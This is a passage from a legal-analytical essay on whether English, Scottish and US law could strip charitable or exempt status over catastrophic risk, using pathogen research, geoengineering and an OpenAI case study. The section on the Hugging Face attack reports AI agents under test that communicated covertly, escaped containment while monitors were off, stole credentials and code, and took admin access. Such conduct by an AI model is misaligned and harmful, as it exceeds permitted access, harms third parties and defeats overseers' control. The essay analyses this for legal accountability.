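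Lord Reid answered that people can rarely estimate chances mathematically in real life, and that a tribunal has to evaluate them broadly and with good sense. This works if every credible estimate leads to the same result. If the lowest serious estimate in the example were 0.5 per cent, the experts' disagreement would not matter, because even that figure gives 5,000 expected deaths. But if their estimates fell on both sides of the threshold, this approach would not work, and the "clear case" standard would protect the charity.

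A court may also think that politicians should make the decision. Parliaments and safety regulators usually settle questions such as how much danger the public should accept in return for better medicine, and the Upper Tribunal was unwilling to decide a comparable question about private schools. Officials could also abuse a power to remove exemptions because of a forecast, since they would not need to find that an organisation had done anything wrong. In September 2026 the Senate Finance Committee (2026) released a letter objecting to reported plans by senior US Treasury officials to target left-leaning exempt organisations with the midterm elections in mind.

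This objection is partly right, because choosing how much risk to tolerate is political. But the probability of a disaster is a factual matter, even when any estimate of it is very uncertain. A tribunal could avoid some of that political choice by relying on a limit that Parliament or an expert regulator had already set, though it could then do little about a danger that neither had considered.

The charity will be able to claim speculative benefits too. Developers say that advanced AI could cure diseases and greatly speed up science. If a 0.1 per cent chance of a million deaths counts, so should a 0.1 per cent chance of a cure that saves a million people. Adding that chance to the example raises the expected benefit from 500 lives to 1,500, which makes the system beneficial again.

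An objector cannot fairly stop a developer from counting a possible cure as a benefit, but can insist on the same standard of proof for the cure and the catastrophe. A developer that dismisses the catastrophe as speculative would have to put aside the unproved cure as well. If a year of careful testing would only postpone the cure, immediate release gains only one year of its benefit, while the catastrophe would be permanent. A developer may reply that a less careful rival will release a similar system anyway. That could reduce the danger its own release adds, but the Upper Tribunal's remarks on shared harm suggest that it would not be a complete defence.

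Finally, the argument seems to threaten the charitable status of much ordinary science. Almost any laboratory could conceivably start a disaster, and if the imagined death toll is large enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance outweighs a modest benefit. Lord Reid's exclusion of speculative chances helps here, as does the requirement in *In re H* that a risk rest on proved facts. Someone challenging a charity would need to identify how the disaster could happen and produce evidence for each step. They could do this for some charities, but not for a university chemistry department.

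### Dangerous pathogens

Charities have long studied dangerous viruses to prevent epidemics, and the work carries some chance of starting one. The best-known example is EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit whose mission is to protect people, animals and the environment from emerging infectious diseases. In 2014 the US government gave it a grant to study the risk from bat coronaviruses, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China carried out part of the research.

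HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), a record compiled by the US health department, describes the safety conditions on EcoHealth's funding. In 2016 officials asked whether some of the planned work was gain-of-function research, which here means research that might make certain viruses more dangerous or more easily spread among mammals. The government had stopped new funding for such work in 2014. EcoHealth replied that its altered viruses were very unlikely to be able to cause disease. The officials let the work continue on the condition that, if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the strain it came from, EcoHealth would stop the experiments with it and tell them.

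EcoHealth's report on the fifth year of the grant arrived in August 2021, almost two years late. Officials thought that one experiment in it might have crossed the limit. EcoHealth said this was the same experiment it had described a year earlier, but the government's experts thought it was probably a different one. The officials asked for the original laboratory notebooks, which EcoHealth did not have. EcoHealth forwarded the request to Wuhan, but the notebooks did not come. In August 2022 the government ended the Wuhan institute's part of the grant.

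In January 2025 the department barred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, from federal funding for five years (House Oversight Committee, *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak*, 2025). The formal ground, given in a notice from HHS (2025), was that EcoHealth lacked the "present responsibility" to take part in federal programmes, a test of whether the government can trust a recipient with public money. The department did not have to estimate the chance that the research would cause a pandemic, compare that chance with the value of the research, or show that EcoHealth had caused Covid-19. Democratic congressional staff wrote, in the title of a report in the department's record, that EcoHealth did not cause the pandemic but did engage in questionable professional conduct.

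Neither a court nor the IRS seems to have decided whether the danger of this research was inconsistent with EcoHealth's charitable status. A challenge would have been difficult because the government had paid for the work. Its policy on such research had also changed from a funding pause in 2014 to case-by-case review in 2017, so it is hard to call that policy fundamental and beyond doubt. IBTimes UK's *Ecohealth Alliance Faces Criminal DOJ Probe After Funding Risky Wuhan Lab Research* (2026) reported in July that the US Justice Department was investigating the organisation, amid allegations that it had obstructed federal inquiries and broken its grant terms. If the investigation led to convictions, the illegality doctrine might apply, but because of the obstruction rather than the danger of the research.

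In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which affects livestock, broke out on farms near Pirbright in Surrey. Investigators traced the virus to a site that a vaccine company shared with the Institute for Animal Health, a registered charity, and it had probably escaped through leaking drains. The government's response concentrated on biosecurity and regulation, and the institute, now called the Pirbright Institute, is still a charity. Its continued charitable status fits English law well, since nobody doubted that research on animal disease was beneficial or that better drains could make it safer.

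One American challenge did rely on risk. Judicial Watch's *Senator on Panel That Oversees IRS Asks Tax Agency to Strip Conservative Group of Nonprofit Status* reports that a senator asked the IRS to review the exemption of Turning Point USA, a conservative student organisation, over events that might have spread Covid-19. The senator said that the organisation had recklessly put children and others at risk. The request did not depend on proof that anyone had caught the disease. But the senator also accused the organisation of openly violating local Covid rules, so risk was not the only ground. The request does not appear to have led to a revocation.

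### Geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by spreading fine particles in the upper atmosphere. On a large scale, it might disrupt rainfall over whole regions, and temperatures could rise very fast if it stopped suddenly. Several non-profits fund or conduct research on it, including Harvard University and SilverLining, an American organisation that promotes research on climate interventions.

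Opponents have mostly tried to stop particular experiments. Harvard researchers planned to release a small amount of material from a high-altitude balloon, but cancelled a test flight in Sweden in 2021 after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Sámi people. Harvard ended the project in 2024. The same year, the city council of Alameda, California, stopped a University of Washington team from spraying sea-salt particles from a retired aircraft carrier, although the city's consultants had found no significant danger to health. No court or tax authority seems to have considered whether such research is charitable. The Trump administration threatened Harvard's tax exemption in 2025, but over other matters.

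A challenge to these bodies would be weak at present, because a small experiment cannot change the climate and its results might show that large-scale use is too dangerous. The serious risk would come from deployment, most likely by a government. Florida made geoengineering a crime in 2025, so an exempt body that organised releases there could lose its status under the illegality doctrine without anyone having to estimate the danger.

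People who feared a catastrophe from work on viruses or the climate turned to funders, safety regulators and local permit authorities, which can stop a project much sooner than a dispute over charitable status can. An AI developer may need neither a grant nor a permit, and the organisation that does the research often deploys the result. Charitable status might therefore matter more for AI than it has in those fields, if the evidence of danger is good enough.

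### What a tribunal would hear about AI

An objector in 2026 could start with surveys of experts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effects of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. About two-thirds of respondents thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

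These percentages are far above the threshold in the worked example, but they cover all future AI, not one developer's next model. AI researchers are also not necessarily good forecasters. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts gave a median estimate of 12 per cent for the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Forecasters with strong records on other questions put it at about 2 per cent, and months of discussion did little to bring the groups' estimates closer.

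A tribunal would probably treat these figures as opinion, much as the Upper Tribunal treated the educational experts' views on private schools. But the surveys would make it hard for a charity to argue that only a fringe believes in the danger.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and about thirty countries support, would carry more authority because it reviews the research and records where experts disagree. Its first full edition, in January 2025, reported that some experts thought it implausible that people would lose control of AI systems, some thought it likely, and others thought the probability modest but the harm serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

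"Could not rule out" is a good reason for caution, but under the majority's approach in *In re H* it is not a fact on which a court can base a finding of risk. An objector would do better to cite the underlying test results, which might show how much the model had helped people with particular steps.

Developers' own risk reports are useful because a company has little reason to exaggerate the danger of its products. In a 2025 report on sabotage risk, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk that misaligned actions by its models would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. An objector could present this as an admission that the risk is real. The charity could answer that a "very low" risk is what Lord Reid meant by a chance to be ignored. But "very low" could mean 0.01 or 0.1 per cent, and the answer in the worked example changes between those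 two figures. More capable models have also since replaced the ones Anthropic assessed, so a tribunal would need a new report for each important release.

The charity could also call sceptics. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will spread through society gradually and that people will be able to keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. They regarded catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful aims of its own, as a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, though further research might settle it. They compared it with an asteroid that astronomers briefly thought had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements ruled out an impact.

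The comparison helps the charity less than it might seem to. Before astronomers had better measurements, a 2 per cent chance of a major impact was worth taking seriously, and nobody would have called it charitable to make an impact more likely. But astronomers calculated that figure from measurements of the asteroid's path, and AI researchers have no equally reliable basis for predicting how a model will behave.

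On this evidence, an objector could probably persuade a tribunal that advanced AI carries a real possibility of catastrophe. The objector would find it much harder to show how much one charity's system adds to that possibility, which the tribunal would need to know to weigh the danger against the system's benefits.

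## Applying the tests to a risky AI deployment

OpenAI is the natural test case because a charity controls it. In July 2026 its AI agents broke into another company's computers, and in November California sued both the charity and the company it controls. An objector can use the attack as evidence about one particular developer, which a survey of experts doesn't provide.

The attack did limited harm. The harder case is still a release that breaks no law and has hurt nobody, when some of the company's safety staff fear a catastrophe and others disagree.

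### OpenAI and Anthropic

The OpenAI Foundation (OpenAI, Inc. until 2025) is a Delaware non-profit corporation with section 501(c)(3) status and headquarters in San Francisco. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that makes ChatGPT. It took a stake of about 26 per cent when the company adopted its present form in October 2025. Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock rather than the size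 of its stake. This stock gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the restructuring because they supervise charitable assets. California's terms are in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI also signed. The main safety terms are:

- The company has the same mission as the Foundation.
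- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.

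The company must also give the Foundation the staff and other resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or control. In return, the attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring, but he reserved all his rights.

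Delaware obtained similar commitments, including one that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, would not serve on the company's board (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, Not For Private Gain found that Kolter was still the only Foundation director who was not on the company's board.

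Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's directors and exists to protect its mission, is not a charity. Anthropic therefore has no charitable status to lose, however dangerous its models are. It is still subject to company law and to statutes on AI safety.

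### When the company's acts count as the charity's

American tax law normally treats a charity and its subsidiary as separate. In *Moline Properties* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a corporation is a taxpayer distinct from its owner if it has a business purpose or carries on a business. The IRS's lawyers have applied the same approach to charities. They attribute a subsidiary's activities to its parent only if the subsidiary is the parent's arm or agent, for example because the parent runs its daily affairs. The parent's power to appoint the subsidiary's directors is not enough by itself. OpenAI Group has its own managers, employees and outside investors, so it would be hard to call it an arm of the Foundation.

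The safety committee's members are officials of the charity, so if the company brings them a release and they approve it, the charity has made a decision. Under the IRS's attribution rule for illegal acts, what officials do with the organisation's authority counts as the organisation's act. The term that gives the Foundation the most power to stop a dangerous release therefore also makes it harder for the Foundation to deny responsibility for one. If employees start a dangerous test without telling the committee, the test is much less clearly the charity's act, though the directors may still be at fault for not asking.

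The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in a lawsuit that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for information had delayed others. He said the company had not pushed back. However, *Not For Private Gain*, which reports this testimony, points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained which decisions it counts as safety and security decisions. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the approval right extends.

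Attribution matters less under the English and Scottish tests. The Foundation pursues its purpose mainly through the company, so an English tribunal assessing the consequences of that purpose would have to consider what the company does. In Scotland, OSCR would probably treat control of the company as one of the Foundation's functions and ask how well the Foundation exercised it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

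Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. The AI agents that attacked it could carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability in an environment it believed was isolated.

There had been warnings for about two months, which Not For Private Gain describes using OpenAI's disclosures and other public material. From May 12, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were communicating on an improvised message board. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.

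The agents then found another way to communicate and got back onto the internet. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack, which lasted a weekend. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied several private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. The monitors that OpenAI uses to check its models' reasoning for signs of trouble were not running on these tests. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents were responsible, and realised it only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

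Models from Anthropic and Meta have also entered other organisations' systems without permission, after someone accidentally left them in an environment that was not isolated. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious of these.

Stealing code and credentials is far less serious than causing mass death. But the incident shows that OpenAI's agents can escape from its test environment, and that its staff carried on testing after seeing signs of trouble. It also happened before any public release, so a rule that applied only when a company put a model on sale would not have covered it.

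### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the Foundation and the company in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites a statute prohibiting unfair competition, which in California includes unlawful and deceptive business practices, and another allowing public officials to stop a public nuisance. It cites no charity statute, and in his opening allegations Bonta calls OpenAI "a leading artificial intelligence business" without mentioning its charitable mission. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) likewise reports only consumer protection and nuisance claims.

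Bonta alleges the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

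*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that, since the attack, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

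In September 2025, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, Bonta had already said that the safe deployment of AI was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that his office would enforce it (MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025)). He may have preferred other laws in 2026 because they allow penalties and orders directly against the company that ran the tests, while charity law mostly concerns the Foundation's directors and property. A penalty against the Foundation would also have to come out of charitable funds. Since he reserved his rights in 2025, he could presumably bring a charity claim later.

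### The English weighing test

Suppose the Foundation were an English charity. Its purpose closely resembles "to advance AI for humanity's benefit", which would probably be charitable. An objector would therefore need a clear case that the purpose does more harm than good.

The objector could now offer better evidence than forecasts. If OpenAI did lose control of its agents 80 times, that is the sort of established fact on which the majority in *In re H* would let a court base a finding of risk. The objector would still have to link escaped agents that steal code to a catastrophe. A tribunal might accept that more capable agents could do far more damage, but it would have no agreed way to estimate how likely that damage is.

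OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out would not help it much, because the Upper Tribunal rejected a similar argument in the private schools case. The tribunal did require evidence of the institution's own part in the harm, but here the objector would have that evidence.

The claim would probably fail because it concerns the Foundation's methods rather than its purpose. The Foundation's mission doesn't require it to test dangerous agents in a leaky environment or switch off its monitors. Its safety committee can halt a release, so the organisation already has a way to be more careful. An objector might answer that a company with investors and rivals can't slow down, so recklessness is the only realistic way for the Foundation to operate. Kolter's evidence that the committee had twice delayed models would count against this.

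The Charity Commission would more likely investigate the trustees. It could ask what they knew about the message board and why nobody stopped the tests. A formal inquiry would give it the power to block a reckless release.

California's memorandum resembles the Preston Down Trust's deed of variation. In both cases an official had serious concerns and obtained binding promises about how the organisation would behave, without finding that it had ceased to be charitable. But the trust needed the Commission's approval to get onto the register, whereas OpenAI had been an exempt charity for years and needed the attorney general not to oppose a transaction. It may not need his approval before its next release.

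The objector's position would be weaker in the release case. A disagreement among the safety staff shows that the danger is worth investigating, but it doesn't clearly establish anything more. If the committee had read both sides' reasons and added safeguards, even a complaint against the trustees would be difficult.

### The Scottish disbenefit test

An objector would have a stronger case in Scotland, because OSCR examines what a body does. Like the unqualified medical work in the orphanage case, the attack on Hugging Face resulted from a continuing practice whose danger is easy to understand.

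The orphanage charity said it would carry on as before, while OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards. OSCR would have to decide whether the new safeguards work. That is a much more technical question than whether someone is qualified to treat children. OSCR would also have to weigh the danger against everything else the Foundation does, including its grants and the use people get from ChatGPT.

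Under Scottish law, OSCR also weighs private benefit against public benefit, and the company's investors may make a great deal of money from the same work that creates the danger. Their profits would not disqualify the Foundation by themselves, but they would make its public benefit look smaller in comparison.

If a charity no longer meets the test, OSCR can remove it from the register or direct it to take steps to meet the test again. OSCR would most likely issue the Foundation a direction about monitoring and containment, and remove it if the problems continued. In the release case, the objector would have no incident to cite and would need evidence that a catastrophe was likely, however OSCR interprets "likely".

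### Whether there is a public policy against the risk

In *Bob Jones University*, Chief Justice Burger required "no doubt" about the policy and found evidence for it in all three branches of the federal government. The most relevant American statutes on catastrophic AI risk, however, are state laws.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

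- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition helps an objector considerably. A legislature has recognised loss of control as a possible cause of catastrophe, covered risk from developing and using a model as well as from deploying it, and not required the disaster to be more likely than not.

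But the Act mostly regulates what developers disclose. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, report before releasing a new model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. No provision forbids a release because the risk is too high. A developer could therefore disclose a serious risk, follow its own framework, and release the model without violating SB 53.

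New York came closer to adopting the rule an objector needs. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewritten version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, left out the prohibition. The objector's opponent could fairly point out that New York considered a ban on unreasonably risky deployment and decided against it.

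The federal record is even less helpful to an objector, because the executive branch has reversed itself within a few years and has opposed some of the state laws on which an objector would rely. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In December 2025 Trump signed another order, which called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

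Congress has not settled the matter either. Barmann (2026) notes in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that a comprehensive AI bill was still pending in November 2026, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI also has a contract with the Pentagon, so it would be hard to argue that the executive had condemned the development of systems it was buying.

Defining the policy more generally, as opposition to mass death, would not be enough for an objector. All three branches agree on that policy, and helping someone build a biological weapon is already a federal crime. But Burger required the body's activity to be contrary to the policy. Bob Jones University adopted its dating rules on purpose, whereas a developer that releases a model with safeguards is trying not to cause mass death, even if it takes too great a risk. To treat the risk itself as contrary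 to policy, the objector would need official agreement about how much risk is too much, and there is none.

The Foundation would therefore almost certainly keep its exemption under this doctrine, both after the attack and after a disputed release. That could change if Congress enacted a limit on catastrophic risk and the executive and the courts consistently applied it, though an objector might then find it easier to rely on the statute itself under the illegality doctrine.

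### Looking for a broken law

If a person had broken into Hugging Face's servers, it would probably have been a crime. But the federal computer fraud statute requires intentional access, and nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended the agents to attack another company. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and wrote that it "may have violated State and federal law". The IRS would usually wait for a court to rule on such an allegation.

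SB 53 may not cover the attack very well. Under its reporting rules, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents' use of a secret message board during a hacking test meets those conditions.

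OpenAI might also have broken its own published framework, which SB 53 makes enforceable. The company issued a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with the Act and with European rules. Not For Private Gain criticises it as weaker than the company's older Preparedness Framework, partly because it largely applies to models the company releases to outsiders. A weaker framework is harder to breach, but SB 53 requires a framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use too, so a serious gap there could itself be a violation.

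These difficulties may partly explain why Bonta chose older and broader laws. If he wins, the judgment would give the IRS the court finding it normally looks for. It might also resolve the attribution problem, because the Foundation is a defendant, as it is in a suit that the Florida Attorney General's Office brought against OpenAI in June 2026. But a judge could hold only the company liable, and a settlement without an admission of liability would produce no finding.

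Even a judgment against the Foundation would leave room to argue about how substantial the illegal activity was and whether it was intentional. On the first point, OpenAI would compare the eighty losses of control with the whole of its testing, much as the IRS's lawyers measured minor pollution offences against all of a charity's operations. On the second, the IRS has treated deliberate lawbreaking as much worse than accidents, and a nuisance can be unintentional. An objector would therefore have a considerably better case if the court accepted Bonta's allegation that OpenAI acted knowingly.

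This doctrine does not apply to a release that breaks no law, and it would be hard to establish in advance that the release is a nuisance. In *Hunt v. OpenAI*, Tamlyn Hunt, a Hawaii resident and AI safety advocate, asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures. OpenAI answered that nuisance claims "do not apply to potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product (MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025)). According to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the judge found that Hunt lacked standing but allowed Hunt to amend most of the claims. Unlike Hunt, a state attorney general would not have to show a personal injury, but would still have to persuade a court that a danger can be a nuisance before it has hurt anyone.

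### What the Foundation's directors owe the public

State charity law offers the most promising claim, although it would not change the Foundation's status. Under California law, a charity's assets are "dedicated exclusively for charitable purposes", and the attorney general must ensure that the charity uses them accordingly, as campaigners argued in the *Petition Complaint to AG re OpenAI's Violations of Charitable Trust*. According to the memorandum, the Foundation's directors also owe duties of loyalty and care under Delaware law to the Foundation, its mission and the public it exists to benefit.

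Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor a danger at the centre of their business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), contaminated ice cream from the Blue Bell company had killed three people. The state's supreme court let a stockholder sue the directors because, on the facts alleged, the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, for example by making no effort to set up a reporting system or by knowingly ignoring its warnings, so a bad outcome alone is not enough. The case involved an ordinary company, but its reasoning would apply at least as well to a charity whose mission depends on safe AI.

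The Foundation has a system, since its safety committee oversees the company's practices and has delayed models, but it is much less clear whether that system worked. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the message board, the June warning or the crashed server. It also found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time, has its own staff. The directors could not easily blame the company for any lack of staff, because the memorandum gives precedence to their own view of what the Foundation reasonably needs.

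An attorney general could demand the committee's records to find out what it knew, which would largely decide the claim. If the committee learned of the escapes in June and did nothing, its members would have to justify that. If managers hid the escapes from it, the complaint would be mainly against the managers. If nobody had ever arranged for such reports to reach the committee, the facts would begin to resemble those in *Marchand*.

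The duty to consider only the mission could matter more in the release case. If the company's directors approved a model partly because a delay would have cost revenue, they would have broken the charter's rule even if the model turned out to be harmless. Board papers or messages, for example, might prove the breach, and nobody would have to estimate the chance of disaster.

However, the mission can justify speed as well as caution. Directors could argue that humanity is safer if OpenAI reaches AGI before a less careful rival, and that the company must release models to stay ahead. This argument also suits investors, but it is based on the mission, so a court would probably accept it from directors who sincerely believed it and had considered the warnings. The rule thus excludes an improper motive but does not limit how much risk directors may take.

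A court came close to considering OpenAI's charitable duties in *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the organisation and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The *First Amended Complaint* (2024) made 26 claims, including breach of charitable trust, self-dealing and unfair competition. The case was mainly about whether OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its non-profit purpose for profit, rather than the danger of any model. The trial ended in May 2026 with a decision that Musk had sued too late, so nobody ruled on whether there had been a breach of charitable trust. An appeal court would have to deal with the time limit before reaching that question.

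California's attorney general had declined to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Tong, in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported in April 2025 that the attorney general's office did not see how the lawsuit served the public interest, and thought Musk appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. The attorney general's legal position is much stronger than Musk's. He doesn't need to show that he gave money in reliance on a promise. California law generally gives him ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, and Musk's delay would not bind him.

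### "Public benefit" in company law

"Public benefit" has a different meaning when it describes a company. Under Delaware's corporation statute, a public benefit is "a positive effect (or reduction of negative effects)" on one or more categories of people, communities or interests, other than stockholders' financial interests as stockholders. The effect may be, for example, scientific, medical or technological.

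This definition does not require a company to deduct the harm it causes from the benefit it produces. A company that cures a disease in one town and poisons the water in another has had a positive effect on one category of people. The words in brackets only let a company count a reduction in some harm, such as pollution, as a benefit. An AI company can therefore name a public benefit in its charter and remain a public benefit corporation while creating a risk far larger than the benefit.

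Harm is instead relevant to the directors' duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter. In a catastrophe the second group might include everyone, but only stockholders can enforce the duty. To do so, they need 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The statute also protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it.

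The model benefit corporation legislation, which many other states have based their laws on, is closer to the charity tests. It requires a company to pursue a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", measured against a third-party standard. "Taken as a whole" could mean that good and bad effects are added together, or that the company must consider all of society rather than one favoured group. Both readings include the people in the town with the poisoned water.

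The model act therefore subtracts harm from benefit better than Delaware's statute does, but its test is the impact of a company's business. A risk that has not materialised may have had no impact yet, unless the third-party standard counts it. A company that fails the test does not automatically lose its legal form, but its directors, or shareholders with a large enough holding, can sue to make it pursue the benefit. The model act does not govern OpenAI Group or Anthropic, which are both Delaware companies.

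Delaware's definition applies to both companies in the same way, but their directors have different duties when making decisions about safety. Under the statute, Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' interests against the other interests. OpenAI's directors must disregard stockholders' interests, because the attorneys general made this a condition of not opposing the restructuring. This table gives the most likely result under each test for both the attack and a disputed release.

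| Test | Likeliest outcome | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| English weighing test (hypothetical) | The Foundation stays a charity; the Commission may investigate its trustees | A clear case that the purpose itself, however carefully pursued, does more harm than good |
| Scottish disbenefit test (hypothetical) | After the attack, a direction to improve safety; after a disputed release, probably no action | Clear evidence of how likely and how serious the future harm is |
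| American public policy doctrine | The Foundation keeps its exemption | Agreement among the three federal branches on how much risk is too much |
| Illegality doctrine | The Foundation keeps its exemption, unless a judgment on the attack reopens the matter | A finding of serious, substantial illegality by the Foundation itself; for the release, any broken law |
| State charity duties | The Foundation stays a charity; its directors may face a claim | Evidence of what the safety committee knew and why directors approved the decision |
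| Delaware's definition of public benefit | OpenAI Group and Anthropic remain public benefit corporations | A rule that deducts harm from benefit |
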